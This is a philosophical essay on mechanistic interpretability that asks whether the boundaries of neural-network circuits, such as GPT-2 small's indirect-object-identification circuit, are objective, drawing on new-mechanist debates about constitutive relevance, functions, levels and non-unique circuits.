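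In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can intervene in this way on a whole with respect to its parts. One of their examples is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. As the leaves fold, certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The folding cannot change unless at least one of these cellular activities changes, so anything that alters the folding also alters some part of the mechanism. This could happen in three ways: the cause might affect the part through the whole, the whole through the part, or each separately.

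Either of the first two options would make the part and the whole cause and effect. Most mechanists reject this, because causes and effects must be distinct events and a whole is not distinct from its parts. The remaining option is that the intervention affects the part and the whole separately, which the definition of an ideal intervention forbids. Touching a mimosa is therefore not an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the cells, and no other intervention would be. Baumgartner and Gebharter read mutual manipulability as both necessary and sufficient for being a component, and on that reading no mechanism has any components.

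The same argument applies to a neural network. Nobody can change how GPT-2 small processes a sentence while leaving every head and MLP block unchanged, and then measure the effect on the heads, because the processing consists of what those components do.

Some philosophers have tried to solve this problem by changing the theory of causation. Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, but this implies that every mechanism contains instantaneous causal loops. Woodward later relaxed the definition of an intervention so that intervening on a whole may also change the parts it depends on. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that, under the relaxed definition, mutual manipulability again makes wholes and parts count as each other's causes.

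Gualtiero Piccinini gives a simpler reply in the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. Scientists routinely perform top-down experiments, so the objection must misdescribe what they do. In Piccinini's view, they intervene on the *input* to the whole, and the effect then spreads through the parts. This seems right, since a researcher who changes the names in a prompt changes the network's input and doesn't need a way to act on its behaviour as a whole.

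### Relevance as lying between input and output

Craver and colleagues build their revised criterion on the same idea. They treat the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input and ends with an output, and count a part as relevant if its activity lies causally between the two:

input → … → activity of the part → … → output

Four conditions are together enough to establish this:

- If the researcher supplies the input but inhibits the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
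- If the researcher stimulates the part, the output appears.
- If the researcher supplies the input and the output appears, the part is active too.
- The activity that the researcher inhibits or stimulates matches the activity that the input produces, in kind and roughly in amount.

This suits language models well, because their inputs and outputs are known exactly. Inhibiting a part corresponds to noising, and stimulating it corresponds to denoising. The remaining experiment only requires recording activations on ordinary prompts.

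The matching condition also helps here. Craver and colleagues observe that brushing a worm's head makes the ALML neuron fire faster but can't kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can. The lethal experiment therefore shows nothing about how the worm responds to touch. Similarly, an activation far outside the range any prompt produces may change a model's output without showing what the component normally does. Activation patching is safer in this respect because the inserted value comes from a real run.

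Craver and colleagues regard these experiments only as evidence of relevance. On their view, a part is relevant if it lies causally between input and output, and the experiments can miss such a part. Each human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own, so removing one may have no measurable effect, although normally both are at work. The distinction between relevance and evidence for it helps the realist, because overlooking a kidney is then a mistake about the body and doesn't suggest that the surgeon decides the boundary. It also implies that the redundant parts B1 and B2 in the earlier example both belong to the mechanism, since both run on every input. A true spare, which does nothing until another part fails, would not belong to the mechanism of an undamaged run. Wang and colleagues' Backup Name Mover Heads come close to being true spares, since they contributed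 little until the researchers disabled the Name Movers.

### How much of a transformer lies between?

A transformer's wiring excludes very little from a mechanism, because all the heads and MLP blocks share the residual stream and so nearly all of them lie between input and output. Among the few exceptions are last-layer computations at earlier words, which cannot affect the prediction at the end of the sentence because no later layer remains to carry them there. Wiring is more useful to biologists, who can sometimes use the absence of a synapse between two neurons as evidence about what causes what, as Craver and colleagues note.

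A connection need not carry any influence, but most of these paths probably do. Attention gives a weight above zero to every word that a head can attend to, so each head at the end of the sentence takes in at least a trace of both names. Just before the network computes the logits, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, so almost anything that a component adds will shift every logit slightly. Changing a name in the prompt will therefore slightly alter the output of nearly every later component, and nearly all of these changes will affect the logit difference. Taken literally, the criterion makes almost the whole network the circuit for IOI, so someone has to decide how much influence is enough before the circuit can be narrowed to 26 heads.

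Baumgartner and Casini argue that "between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that some change in the input affects the part and some change in the part, possibly a different one, affects the output. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, which affects hair growth once it falls below a certain level. If the drug could not lower testosterone that far, there would be a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but the drug would never make a difference to hair growth along that path.

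A stricter reading requires a single influence to pass from the input through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini show that the four conditions do not guarantee this. They construct a system with a background condition that has three settings. In one setting the input affects the part, and in the other two the part affects the output, so no influence passes from input to output through the part. Each experiment still succeeds if it is run in the right setting. Interpretability researchers could wrongly infer such an influence by pooling results from different kinds of sentence. A head might respond to the names in one sentence pattern and affect the answer only in another, and the pooled results would make it look as if the head carries information from the names to the answer.

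Researchers can address this problem by testing the whole route in one fixed context, using activation patching on a single pair of prompts. But this test detects weak influences as well as strong ones, so the stricter reading does not make the circuit much smaller.

Another difficulty is moving from single pairs of prompts to types of behaviour. Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular occurrences, such as one worm reversing once, and leave types of behaviour for later work. Kaiser likewise formulates conditional realism for individual phenomena, each with its own mechanism. Interpretability researchers, however, usually claim to have found a circuit for a type of behaviour, such as completing thousands of sentences correctly. If the relevant components differ from one sentence to the next, the researcher could include those that matter for every sentence, for at least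 one sentence, or on average. A realist about each run has not yet given a reason to prefer one of these options.

The revised criterion is also unclear about background conditions. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the pedal spindle in place, as a component of the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion. Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket cannot lie causally between pedalling and motion, because pedalling does not change it. If it counts merely because it makes the motion possible, then gravity, road friction and a moderate temperature should count too. One could admit only conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but the 2021 account dropped the requirement that components be parts of a larger system. Restoring that requirement would be easy for a neural network but would achieve little, because every fixed weight is a part of the network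 that makes its behaviour possible. Including the bracket also conflicts with Craver's earlier reason for excluding the heartbeat. A network component with constant output resembles both the bracket and the heartbeat, so a realist who follows the 2007 criterion will leave it out of the circuit, while one who follows the 2021 account will include it.

Finally, the revised criterion can be used to include parts in a mechanism but not to exclude them. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether the criterion is meant to describe scientific practice or only to state sufficient conditions. If it only states sufficient conditions, a part that fails the tests may still be relevant. This is a serious limitation for circuits, because a claim about a circuit consists mostly of exclusions. ACDC's circuit for completing dates, for instance, excludes more than 99% of GPT-2 small's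 edges.

In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) objects that the account cannot handle mechanisms with several levels. Kistler argues that if relevance requires nothing more than lying on the causal chain, only chains of activities at the most fundamental level remain. In a transformer, the individual multiplications inside a head lie between input and output just as the head does. So the criterion doesn't settle how finely to divide the network, and a realist needs another argument to settle it.

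### Non-redundant members of sufficient sets

One way to deal with faint influences is to describe the output more coarsely, for example as the correct name getting the higher logit rather than as an exact logit difference. Tiny contributions then make no difference by themselves. But removing a fairly important head may make no difference either if the remaining heads are enough, so we have to ask which combinations of heads suffice.

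The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes as INUS conditions, meaning insufficient but non-redundant parts of conditions that are themselves unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit does not start a house fire by itself, but it may be an indispensable part of a combination, with flammable material and oxygen, that does. The combination is sufficient but unnecessary, because others could also have started a fire. Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch apply this idea to mechanisms. On their approach, a component is a part that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set that is enough for the phenomenon but would not be if any member were removed.

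Kaiser thinks that this captures how components act together, but worries that it also includes mere correlates, which always accompany a real component but contribute nothing themselves. The worry is smaller for neural networks, because a researcher can overwrite one activation and leave another unchanged, however closely the two correlate on ordinary prompts.

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory also relies on minimal sets, and bases its definition of a component on the objection about wholes and parts. If nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its parts, then its components are the parts that belong to some minimal set such that every cause of the phenomenon also affects at least one part in the set. They conclude that both kidneys are components, since each belongs to a minimal set, though perhaps not to the same one. The bicycle's bracket is not a component. Krickel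 had objected to earlier theories of this kind that no experiment can establish a claim about *every* intervention. Baumgartner and Casini accept that researchers can support such claims but not prove them, by repeatedly failing to find an exception.

Minimal sufficient sets can give different circuit boundaries for the same network and phenomenon. Suppose that ten heads each add 1 to the logit difference, and that the model needs a total of at least 3 to count as performing the task. Any three heads are enough and no two are, so there are 120 minimal sufficient sets. If the circuit has to be one of these sets, there are 120 equally good candidates. If it consists of every head that belongs to at least one of them, it contains all ten. If it consists of only the heads that belong to all of them, it is empty.

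The criteria conflict over the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. These heads lower the score of the correct name, but causal betweenness includes them because they lie between the prompt and the output as much as any other head does. The INUS criterion excludes them if the phenomenon is that the model predicts the correct name. A head that only works against that prediction cannot belong to a minimal sufficient set, because the set would still be sufficient without it. Supporters of the two criteria can disagree about these heads while accepting the same measurements.

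A realist can still defend one answer in the example with ten heads. On an undamaged run, all ten are active and contribute to the output, so the mechanism that produces it contains all ten. Three heads would be enough, but that is a fact about a smaller network, not the one being run. This reply gives a single boundary without appealing to anyone's interests, and it is probably the best reply available to a conditional realist. But it includes whatever contributes, which in a transformer means nearly everything. Published circuits are much smaller, so a realist who wants to defend their boundaries also has to find a cut-off in the network itself or make the cut-off part of the phenomenon.

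## Perspectivalism: how boundaries could depend on the explainer

Isolating a small circuit requires a cut-off, and a perspectivalist can take this as a sign that researchers draw the boundaries of circuits. But researchers' interests can affect a boundary in several ways, some of which are compatible with realism. In a mild case, researchers choose which behaviour to explain. They may also choose a theory that divides the network into parts, or decide which of a part's many effects to treat as its function. The most radical claim, which Bechtel has made about biological mechanisms, is that nature contains no such boundaries and scientists impose them.

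### Describing the phenomenon

As Kaiser reports, Lindley Darden wrote in 2008 that identifying a mechanism and its parts is "perspectival", because it depends on which phenomenon scientists want to understand. A conditional realist accepts this. But scientists also have to describe the phenomenon they choose, and Craver and Darden point out that a description uses the language of a particular field, which comes with a stock of entities and activities that people in the field already accept. The description therefore narrows the possible mechanisms before anyone runs an experiment.

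In their 2020 preprint *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, Joe Dewhurst and Alistair Isaac illustrate this with the heart. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump, which let him work out what its muscles do. Evidence can correct a perspective, and Galen's was mistaken rather than just different, because the wall is not a filter.

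Something similar may apply to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The task's name suggests looking for heads that track grammatical roles. Wang and colleagues instead found heads that detect which name has occurred twice and steer the model towards the other one. One could redescribe the behaviour as completing the sentence with the name that has occurred only once. The two descriptions give the same answer on all of the study's test sentences, but not on sentences in which no name is repeated. A conditional realist can treat them as two phenomena, each with its own boundary.

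### Decompositions that do not line up

Stuart Kauffman and William Wimsatt raised a harder problem in the 1970s, before the new mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kauffman studied how developmental biologists explain organisms by dividing them into parts. In a passage that Kaiser discusses, Wimsatt argued that some systems are "interactionally complex", meaning that different theories draw the boundaries between such a system's parts in different places.

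An electrician, for example, divides a house by fuses, and a heating engineer divides it by loops of pipe. One fuse may serve the hall and half of the kitchen, while one loop serves the other half of the kitchen and a bedroom. Neither division follows the walls, and the fuses don't match the loops one to one. Yet both divisions are facts about the house. This may be why Wimsatt could insist on non-coincident boundaries and still call himself a realist. Kaiser quotes his description of this view as realism for a "messy world", where a realist usually settles for local order and doesn't expect a global one.

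Researchers can also divide a transformer in several ways. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that neurons and attention heads often have no single identifiable role, which is why researchers look for more abstract units that spread across them. A head may contribute to several of these units, each of which may involve several heads. A circuit drawn in heads will then have different boundaries from one drawn in the more abstract units.

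Whether this threatens conditional realism depends on how the two circuits are related. The electrician and the heating engineer usually explain different things, such as why the lights went out and why the bedroom is cold, so they don't disagree. But two interpretability researchers may be explaining the same behaviour. If each researcher's circuit can be translated into the other's terms without loss, choosing between them is like choosing between miles and kilometres. Otherwise, the boundary depends on the vocabulary of parts as well as on the system and the phenomenon. The realist then has to show that something about the network itself makes one vocabulary better, or admit that the explainer still has a choice after fixing the phenomenon.

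The way a system divides into parts can depend on context without depending on the explainer. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022) argues that one should divide a system into functional parts relative to its behavioural and physiological circumstances. An attention head in a transformer might likewise copy names in one kind of sentence and do something else in another. Its role would then vary with the prompt, but anyone who examined the same prompt would find the same role. A realist can accept this as easily as the fact that water is solid only at some temperatures.

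### Functions

The heart pumps blood, makes a sound and gives off heat, but an account of circulation mentions only the pumping. In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a theory of how explainers make such selections. As Craver summarises it in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, an item's function is a capacity that appears in an analysis of what some larger system can do. Pumping is the heart's function in an analysis of how the circulatory system transports oxygen. Someone explaining how doctors diagnose diseases with a stethoscope would cite the sound instead.

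According to Dewhurst and Isaac's preprint, Craver later took an antirealist view of functions, arguing in 2013 that the world ultimately contains causal relations but no true functions. They find him less clear about mechanisms. In some places he writes that mechanisms are perspectival too, and in others that perspectives are different views of an organisation that is really there.

In *Functions*, a review of the collection that contains Craver's paper, Davies (2014) argues that functions can be relative to a system without depending on minds. Davies notes that the heart would contribute to circulation, and circulation to keeping the animal alive, even if there were no minds. Davies also criticises a theory on which the functions of tools and techniques depend on their users' shared plans and justified beliefs. Doctors can have good evidence from trials that a treatment works when it doesn't,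 and their belief does not give the treatment that function. Similarly, an attention head does not move names just because someone calls it a Name Mover.

Davies is right about this, but the argument supports only conditional realism. Once someone has specified the larger capacity, it is a fact which parts contribute to it and how. But a system has very many capacities, and Cummins's theory does not favour any of them. Garson's *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* therefore proposes a narrower notion, on which a mechanism must serve a function, not merely produce some effect. On this view, the retina is a mechanism for turning light into electrical signals, but there are no mechanisms for diseases, which result from disrupted mechanisms.

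The difference would matter for language models such as GPT-2 small, which gives the wrong name a higher score in a small fraction of IOI sentences. On Cummins's theory, a researcher can look for the mechanism of these errors as readily as for the mechanism of the successes, whereas on Garson's there is only a mechanism for getting the answer right, which sometimes fails. To apply Garson's notion, a researcher needs a standard for what the network is supposed to do, and a realist needs that standard to be independent of the researcher.

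### From functions to levels

Mechanisms nest inside one another. The firing of a neuron is one step in many mechanisms in the brain, and it has a mechanism of its own, made up of ion channels that open and close. Craver, in *Levels*, defends such levels as a picture of how things are really put together. Dewhurst and Isaac's preprint contains an argument that Craver cannot believe in real levels and also hold that functions are perspectival. It runs roughly as follows:

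1. Which function a part has depends on the explainer's perspective.
2. To assign a function to a part is to pick out some causal influences as its inputs and some of its activities as its outputs.
3. In a mechanism, things that interact causally are on the same level, and the relation between levels is that of parts to wholes.
4. So the assignment of functions determines which things share a level, and this constrains what goes on the levels above and below.
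5. Different perspectives can lead to assignments whose levels do not fit into a single hierarchy.
6. Therefore the levels of a mechanism depend on the explainer's perspective.

The third premise comes from Craver and Bechtel, who hold that apparent causation between levels is always causation within a level combined with the relation of part to whole. For example, the response of light-sensitive pigment in the retina is part of how the eye turns light into nerve signals, not a cause of it.

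One possible objection to the fourth premise is that people can divide a thing into parts before they know what the parts do. Someone who has never seen a clock could still point out the gears, weights and chains of a grandfather clock. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that one could equally divide the clock into left and right halves, or into wooden and metal pieces. Gears seem the natural choice only to someone who already thinks the clock is for keeping time. If its function were to hold a door open, its overall heaviness would matter and the gears would not.

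This reply is less convincing for a clock than for a lump of rock. A clock's gears move as rigid units and turn one another whether or not anyone knows about clocks. But these facts would not single out the gears as the relevant parts for every purpose, which is all the argument requires.

### Neurons and the fields they generate

Dewhurst and Isaac illustrate the fifth premise with two ways neurons affect each other. In chemical synaptic transmission, one neuron releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and bind to another. The two neurons interact, so they are on the same level. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons generates an electromagnetic field that changes how another neuron fires. Dewhurst and Isaac place the field a level above the group because it arises from the group's collective activity. Since the field acts on the other neuron, that neuron must be on the field's level.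 If one neuron sends signals across a synapse to a second and also helps generate a field that affects the second, the two are on the same level according to the synaptic analysis and on different levels according to the ephaptic one.

Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, the published version of the preprint, state the rule that this case breaks. For any item x, let F(x) be its family, meaning everything connected to x by a chain of part–whole relations. Let [x] be its peer group, meaning everything connected to x by a chain of causal interactions. Real levels require that, for every x within the local mechanism,

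F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅

so that nothing is both family and peer. Take x to be the field. The first neuron is in its family, because it is one of the neurons that make up the field. The field interacts with the second neuron, and the second neuron interacts with the first across the synapse. The first neuron is therefore also in the field's peer group, which the rule forbids.

A conditional realist can easily answer the preprint's version of the argument. In that version, synaptic firing and ephaptic coupling are two phenomena, so a realist can expect them to have different mechanisms with different levels. The published version avoids this answer by using a single phenomenon, the firing of one particular neuron as part of a computation in the brain. If synapses and fields both contribute to that firing, the levels conflict even though the phenomenon is fixed. The argument also no longer needs its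 original first premise, that functions are perspectival, because the conflict now comes from the different functions of parts within one mechanism.

The published argument depends on ephaptic coupling playing a role in normal computation. Researchers demonstrated the effect in the 1940s, and it can amplify random activity in trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder of a facial nerve, but its role in healthy brains is still contested. Dewhurst and Isaac cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who cut through tissue from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so that synapses could not carry signals across the cut. Slow waves of activity still spread across it, and in a computer model, the electric field accounted for this spread.

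Dewhurst and Isaac concede that the conflict would disappear if the coupling only caused disease, because a disease would be a separate phenomenon. They use the same reasoning to set aside the case of a surgeon who talks to a patient while operating on the patient's brain. The surgeon and patient are equals in the conversation, but in the operation the surgeon is acting on a part of the patient. Since the scalpel disrupts the patient's speech and the conversation tests whether that speech is normal, the operation and the conversation do not belong to one functional analysis.

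A more serious weakness is the claim that neurons make up the field. A magnet generates a field without being part of it, and one could say the same about neurons. Then the first neuron affects the field, the field affects the second neuron, and all three are on the same level. Dewhurst and Isaac say that the field depends on the neurons' collective activity, but an effect can depend on many causes together without consisting of them.

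The residual stream of a transformer may be a better example, because it is the sum of what the components have written to it. A researcher can describe a head in layer two as sending a signal to a head in layer ten, which puts the two heads on the same level, or describe the later head as responding to the whole stream, of which the earlier head's output is one part. Both descriptions are useful. The later head can read a particular signal, but its input also depends on the whole stream, because the model first rescales the stream according to its overall size. A realist could avoid the conflict by distinguishing the earlier head from its output, since only the output is part of the stream.

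Even if the argument about levels succeeds, it does not settle where a mechanism ends. The two neurons and the field all contribute to the firing on either analysis, so a realist can include all three in the mechanism and leave open how they are arranged into levels. The argument is a problem for realists who think that a collection of causes is a mechanism because it is organised into levels. It supports hierarchy perspectivism in Lee and Dewhurst's sense, which is compatible with realism about boundaries.

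### What remains for a realist

Dewhurst and Isaac do not conclude that everything is perspectival. Their argument does not challenge the claims that entities exist, that some interact with others and that some are parts of others. A realist can add substantive claims about each relation, for instance that nothing is part of itself, but has to give up the rule that causation stays within levels. Dewhurst and Isaac suggest that a realist could look for a weaker rule, or for a principled way of preferring one hierarchy over another. One could also accept that mechanistic explanations describe real things while denying that mechanisms are a special class of structures. At the end of the preprint, one author keeps the perspectival view of functions and gives up real levels, while the other continues to look for objective functions.

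Lena Kästner's 2018 account of mechanistic explanation is perspectival throughout, but she calls it "metaphysically neutral", according to the preprint, and regards it as compatible with realism about mechanisms. This is plausible if a perspective is a way of gaining access to a mechanism, since a researcher who records from single neurons and one who scans whole brains can be studying the same thing. Dewhurst and Isaac object that functions are not like instruments, because researchers assign functions at the start and use them to decide what the model will contain. A successful model therefore cannot by itself vindicate the structure that researchers built into it by assigning those functions.

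Kästner can accept this objection, because neutrality is a weaker claim than realism. If a perspectival account leaves open whether mechanisms have real levels, realism about those levels needs a further argument. Dewhurst and Isaac have a case against people who treat the success of mechanistic explanations as that argument.

### Could training give circuits objective functions?

The preprint's argument fails if functions do not depend on the explainer, and some philosophers hold that functions depend on history instead. On the best-known version of this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Garson extends the view to other selective processes, which, according to the preprint, include learning, the pruning of synapses and technological design. Training a neural network seems to qualify, because it changes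 the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text, and keeps what helps. If the Name Mover Heads copy names because copying names reduced the loss, then copying names is their function regardless of what any researcher thinks.

This could settle some disputes about boundaries. If GPT-2 small acquired its Backup Name Mover Heads through dropout, as Wang and colleagues suggested, then training favoured these heads because they take over when others fail, and backing up is their function. Backing up is not their function if the effect is an accident. Two researchers who disagreed about whether to include the heads in the circuit would then be disagreeing about the network's history, so one of them would be wrong.

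However, training does not reward the network for performing a task that a researcher defined years later. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight w according to the slope of the total loss L. If we sort the training text into kinds of passage, with p_k the share of kind k and L_k the average loss on it, then

∂L/∂w = Σ_k p_k · ∂L_k/∂w

IOI sentences are at most one small term in this sum. All the weights change together, and each changes in response to every kind of text whose prediction it affects. A head that copies names presumably also helped predict dialogue, lists and news reports. The process does not mark off any set of weights as the IOI circuit.

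The parts of a network could still have selected functions. Natural selection also responds to the reproductive success of the whole animal, yet biologists say that hearts are for pumping. Similarly, a head could have the function of copying whatever name it attends to. But that function would be part of the head's contribution to predicting text in general. Training selected for prediction as a whole, and the mechanism for prediction is more or less the entire network. Someone still has to single out IOI to identify a circuit of 26 heads.

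The Negative Name Mover Heads show how much a component's selected function can differ from the task researchers study. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge. If so, their selected function lowers the model's score on the researchers' measure of IOI. A realist who relies on training would have to say that these heads work properly when they oppose the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

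Selection may also fail to settle which function a part has. Davies reports Philippe Huneman's argument that selection can be too blunt to decide between different descriptions of the same response. Suppose a head copies names, and nearly every word it attended to in training was a name. Training would hardly have distinguished a head that copies names from one that copies any word it attends to, although the two would behave differently on unusual prompts. The network's behaviour on new text can show which description fits better, but this is evidence about what the head does now, not about what training selected it for.

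Historical theories of function also pose a problem for interpretability, because they imply that two systems with the same structure can have different functions if their histories differ. Someone could in principle write down the weights of GPT-2 small by chance. The resulting network would compute the same outputs in the same way, but none of its heads would have a selected function, so it would have no mechanisms in Garson's functional sense. Researchers who study a network through its weights and activations would never notice the difference.

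Other theories of objective functions do not require a history of selection. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021), for example, defines functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms. A network is not an organism, so the relevant goals would presumably be those of the people who build or use it. A researcher can be wrong about these goals, but different people have different goals for the same model. The preprint adds that any appeal to objective goals may only move the problem from functions to goals.

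Training therefore helps a realist somewhat to explain what individual heads are for, but very little to decide which heads belong to the circuit for a chosen task.

### Boundaries that scientists impose

In a 2015 paper that Kaiser discusses, Bechtel goes further than any view about functions and claims that "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist". He argues that scientists impose on nature both a mechanism's boundaries and the time scale on which they describe how it works. He relies on Shimon Marom's argument that many biological processes are scale-free in time. Such a process fluctuates in similar ways over seconds, minutes and hours, so no stretch of time is the natural one to study, whereas a heartbeat has a typical duration and one can say when it starts and stops. On this view, the bounded mechanism is an idealisation, literally false but useful for building explanations.

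The part about time doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, because predicting one token takes a fixed number of layers and so has a definite beginning and end. The closest parallel is in the size of effects, since results from the pruning algorithm ACDC suggested that there may be no clear gap between strong and weak edges.

A realist can reply to Bechtel that without boundaries there would be no mechanisms, only loose entities and activities. Kaiser finds this result implausible and suggests that we could instead read Bechtel as offering a theory of explanation with almost no commitments about what exists.

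The reply depends on the premise that a thing exists only if it has a fully determinate set of parts. But there is no exact line where a mountain gives way to the plain, and although surveyors may have to draw one, nobody concludes that the mountain doesn't exist. The leftover entities would not be unconnected either. In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover Heads would still read what the S-Inhibition Heads wrote, whether or not anyone grouped them together. The realist's reply shows at most that Bechtel has to stop treating mechanisms as sharply bounded, which is what Bechtel proposes.

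But the mountain example also counts against Bechtel, because surveyors can disagree about where the foot of a mountain is but can't leave out the summit. A blurred boundary doesn't mean that scientists are free to put it anywhere. Gradually declining effects would support a moderate view, on which some heads clearly belong to a circuit, others clearly don't, and researchers decide about those in between. The more heads there are in between, the less moderate this view is. In the small model that completes Python documentation, the larger of ACDC's two circuits had more than seven times as many edges as the smaller one, so the choice of threshold could account for most of the larger circuit.

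*The metaphysics of evolution* (2017) also supports treating bounded mechanisms as idealisations. It argues that mechanisms in biology are always abstractions from a wider context, and that successful explanations do not show that an organism really is a system of interlocking mechanisms. One reason is that the parts of organisms change, so an explanation works only if they stay stable for long enough. This hardly applies to a trained network whose weights no longer change. The second reason, that biological processes depend on their surroundings to keep them stable, does apply to networks. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for instance, could do the task only because the MLP blocks kept running around it.

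### Pluralism about neural networks

Philosophers who write about interpretability have mostly used the new mechanists' ideas to recommend pluralism. Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations. Williams and colleagues agree, and they criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, independent of why anyone wants to explain it. They find this assumption in how researchers write about "ground truth" features, or about carving networks at their joints. Researchers who make it will conclude that at least one method has failed whenever two methods divide a network differently, even though both divisions may be useful.

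Part of their case is that a biologist can study an ecosystem, an organism, a cell or a molecule, and mechanisms don't belong to any one of these levels more than the others. In practice, the level that matters most depends on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. A conditional realist can agree with all of this. If attention heads consist of smaller parts with their own mechanisms, the explanations nest, and the researcher is choosing which behaviour to explain and in how much detail.

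Williams and colleagues go further and endorse explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention" rather than by whether it mirrors the network's unique real structure. This standard still rules out some circuits, because how overwriting certain heads changes the output is a fact about the network, and a circuit that predicts it wrongly fails for every explainer.

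The pluralist and the realist disagree only when two circuits for the same behaviour both pass the tests. A pluralist can keep both and use whichever suits the purpose, but a conditional realist has to show that one is wrong, that both describe the same mechanism in different terms, or that the researchers had not fully specified the behaviour.

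## Non-uniqueness: several circuits for one behaviour

According to conditional realism, a precisely specified behaviour has one circuit in a given network. Researchers can test this by fixing the network, the behaviour and the criteria for a good circuit, and then counting how many circuits qualify.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. The weights of two suitcases are not identifiable for someone who can only weigh them together, because 10 and 20 kilograms give the same reading as 15 and 15, however often they are weighed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks and call the explanation of a behaviour identifiable if only one explanation meets the researchers' standards. They count two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same purpose and simplify the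 network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, one biologist's description of a cell does not conflict with another's description of its molecules.

If several conflicting circuits meet the standards, one of them may still be the true circuit, and the standards may be too loose to single it out. Or there may be no fact about which circuit is right, in which case conditional realism is false. A third possibility is that the circuits are all versions of one mechanism. On that view, either the part they share or the whole class of interchangeable circuits is real, and only the exact boundary of each circuit is a convention.

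### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer. They found 85 perfect circuits.

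They then searched for interpretations of each circuit that read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. An interpretation had to match the neurons' activations on all the test data, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 did not count as a new interpretation. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues found no unique explanation when they started from the algorithm. They used causal abstraction, which tests whether an algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites some neurons with their values from another input, and does the same to the corresponding step of the algorithm. The score is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Each could be matched to the network with a perfect score, and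 there were 159 such matches in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose steeply with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. But the count fell as they trained a network of fixed size to compute more logical functions at once, up to four, after which the changes were no longer statistically significant. This is probably because a network that computes more functions has fewer spare parts. Language models learn far more than four tasks, but they are also far larger, so we cannot predict from these trends how many interpretations they would have.

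Méloux and colleagues also checked whether better training would remove the problem. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. They could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits there, so the whole network has either none or at least that many.

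These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so the counts could include circuits that consisted of a smaller perfect circuit plus some useless parts. Many of the interpretations also conflict less than they seem to. In one of the XOR networks, the same neuron could be read as NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, or as NOR, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Both readings fit because the neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. Drawing the line between 0 and 1 below the middle range makes the neuron a NAND gate, and drawing it above makes it a NOR gate. A description that keeps all three ranges includes both readings and is more accurate than either. The standards in this case were too loose, and a realist can specify what they left out.

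### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five small language models from the Pythia family, which have public training data and between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture as a control. For each model, they ran the pruning algorithm ACDC on three samples of prompts in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits in total.

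The circuits differed considerably. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that occur in at least one of them. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. But circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

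The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others as on the prompts used to find it. Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition improved performance on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on that one. The researchers took internal activations from a prompt with words of one frequency and inserted them into a run on words of another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

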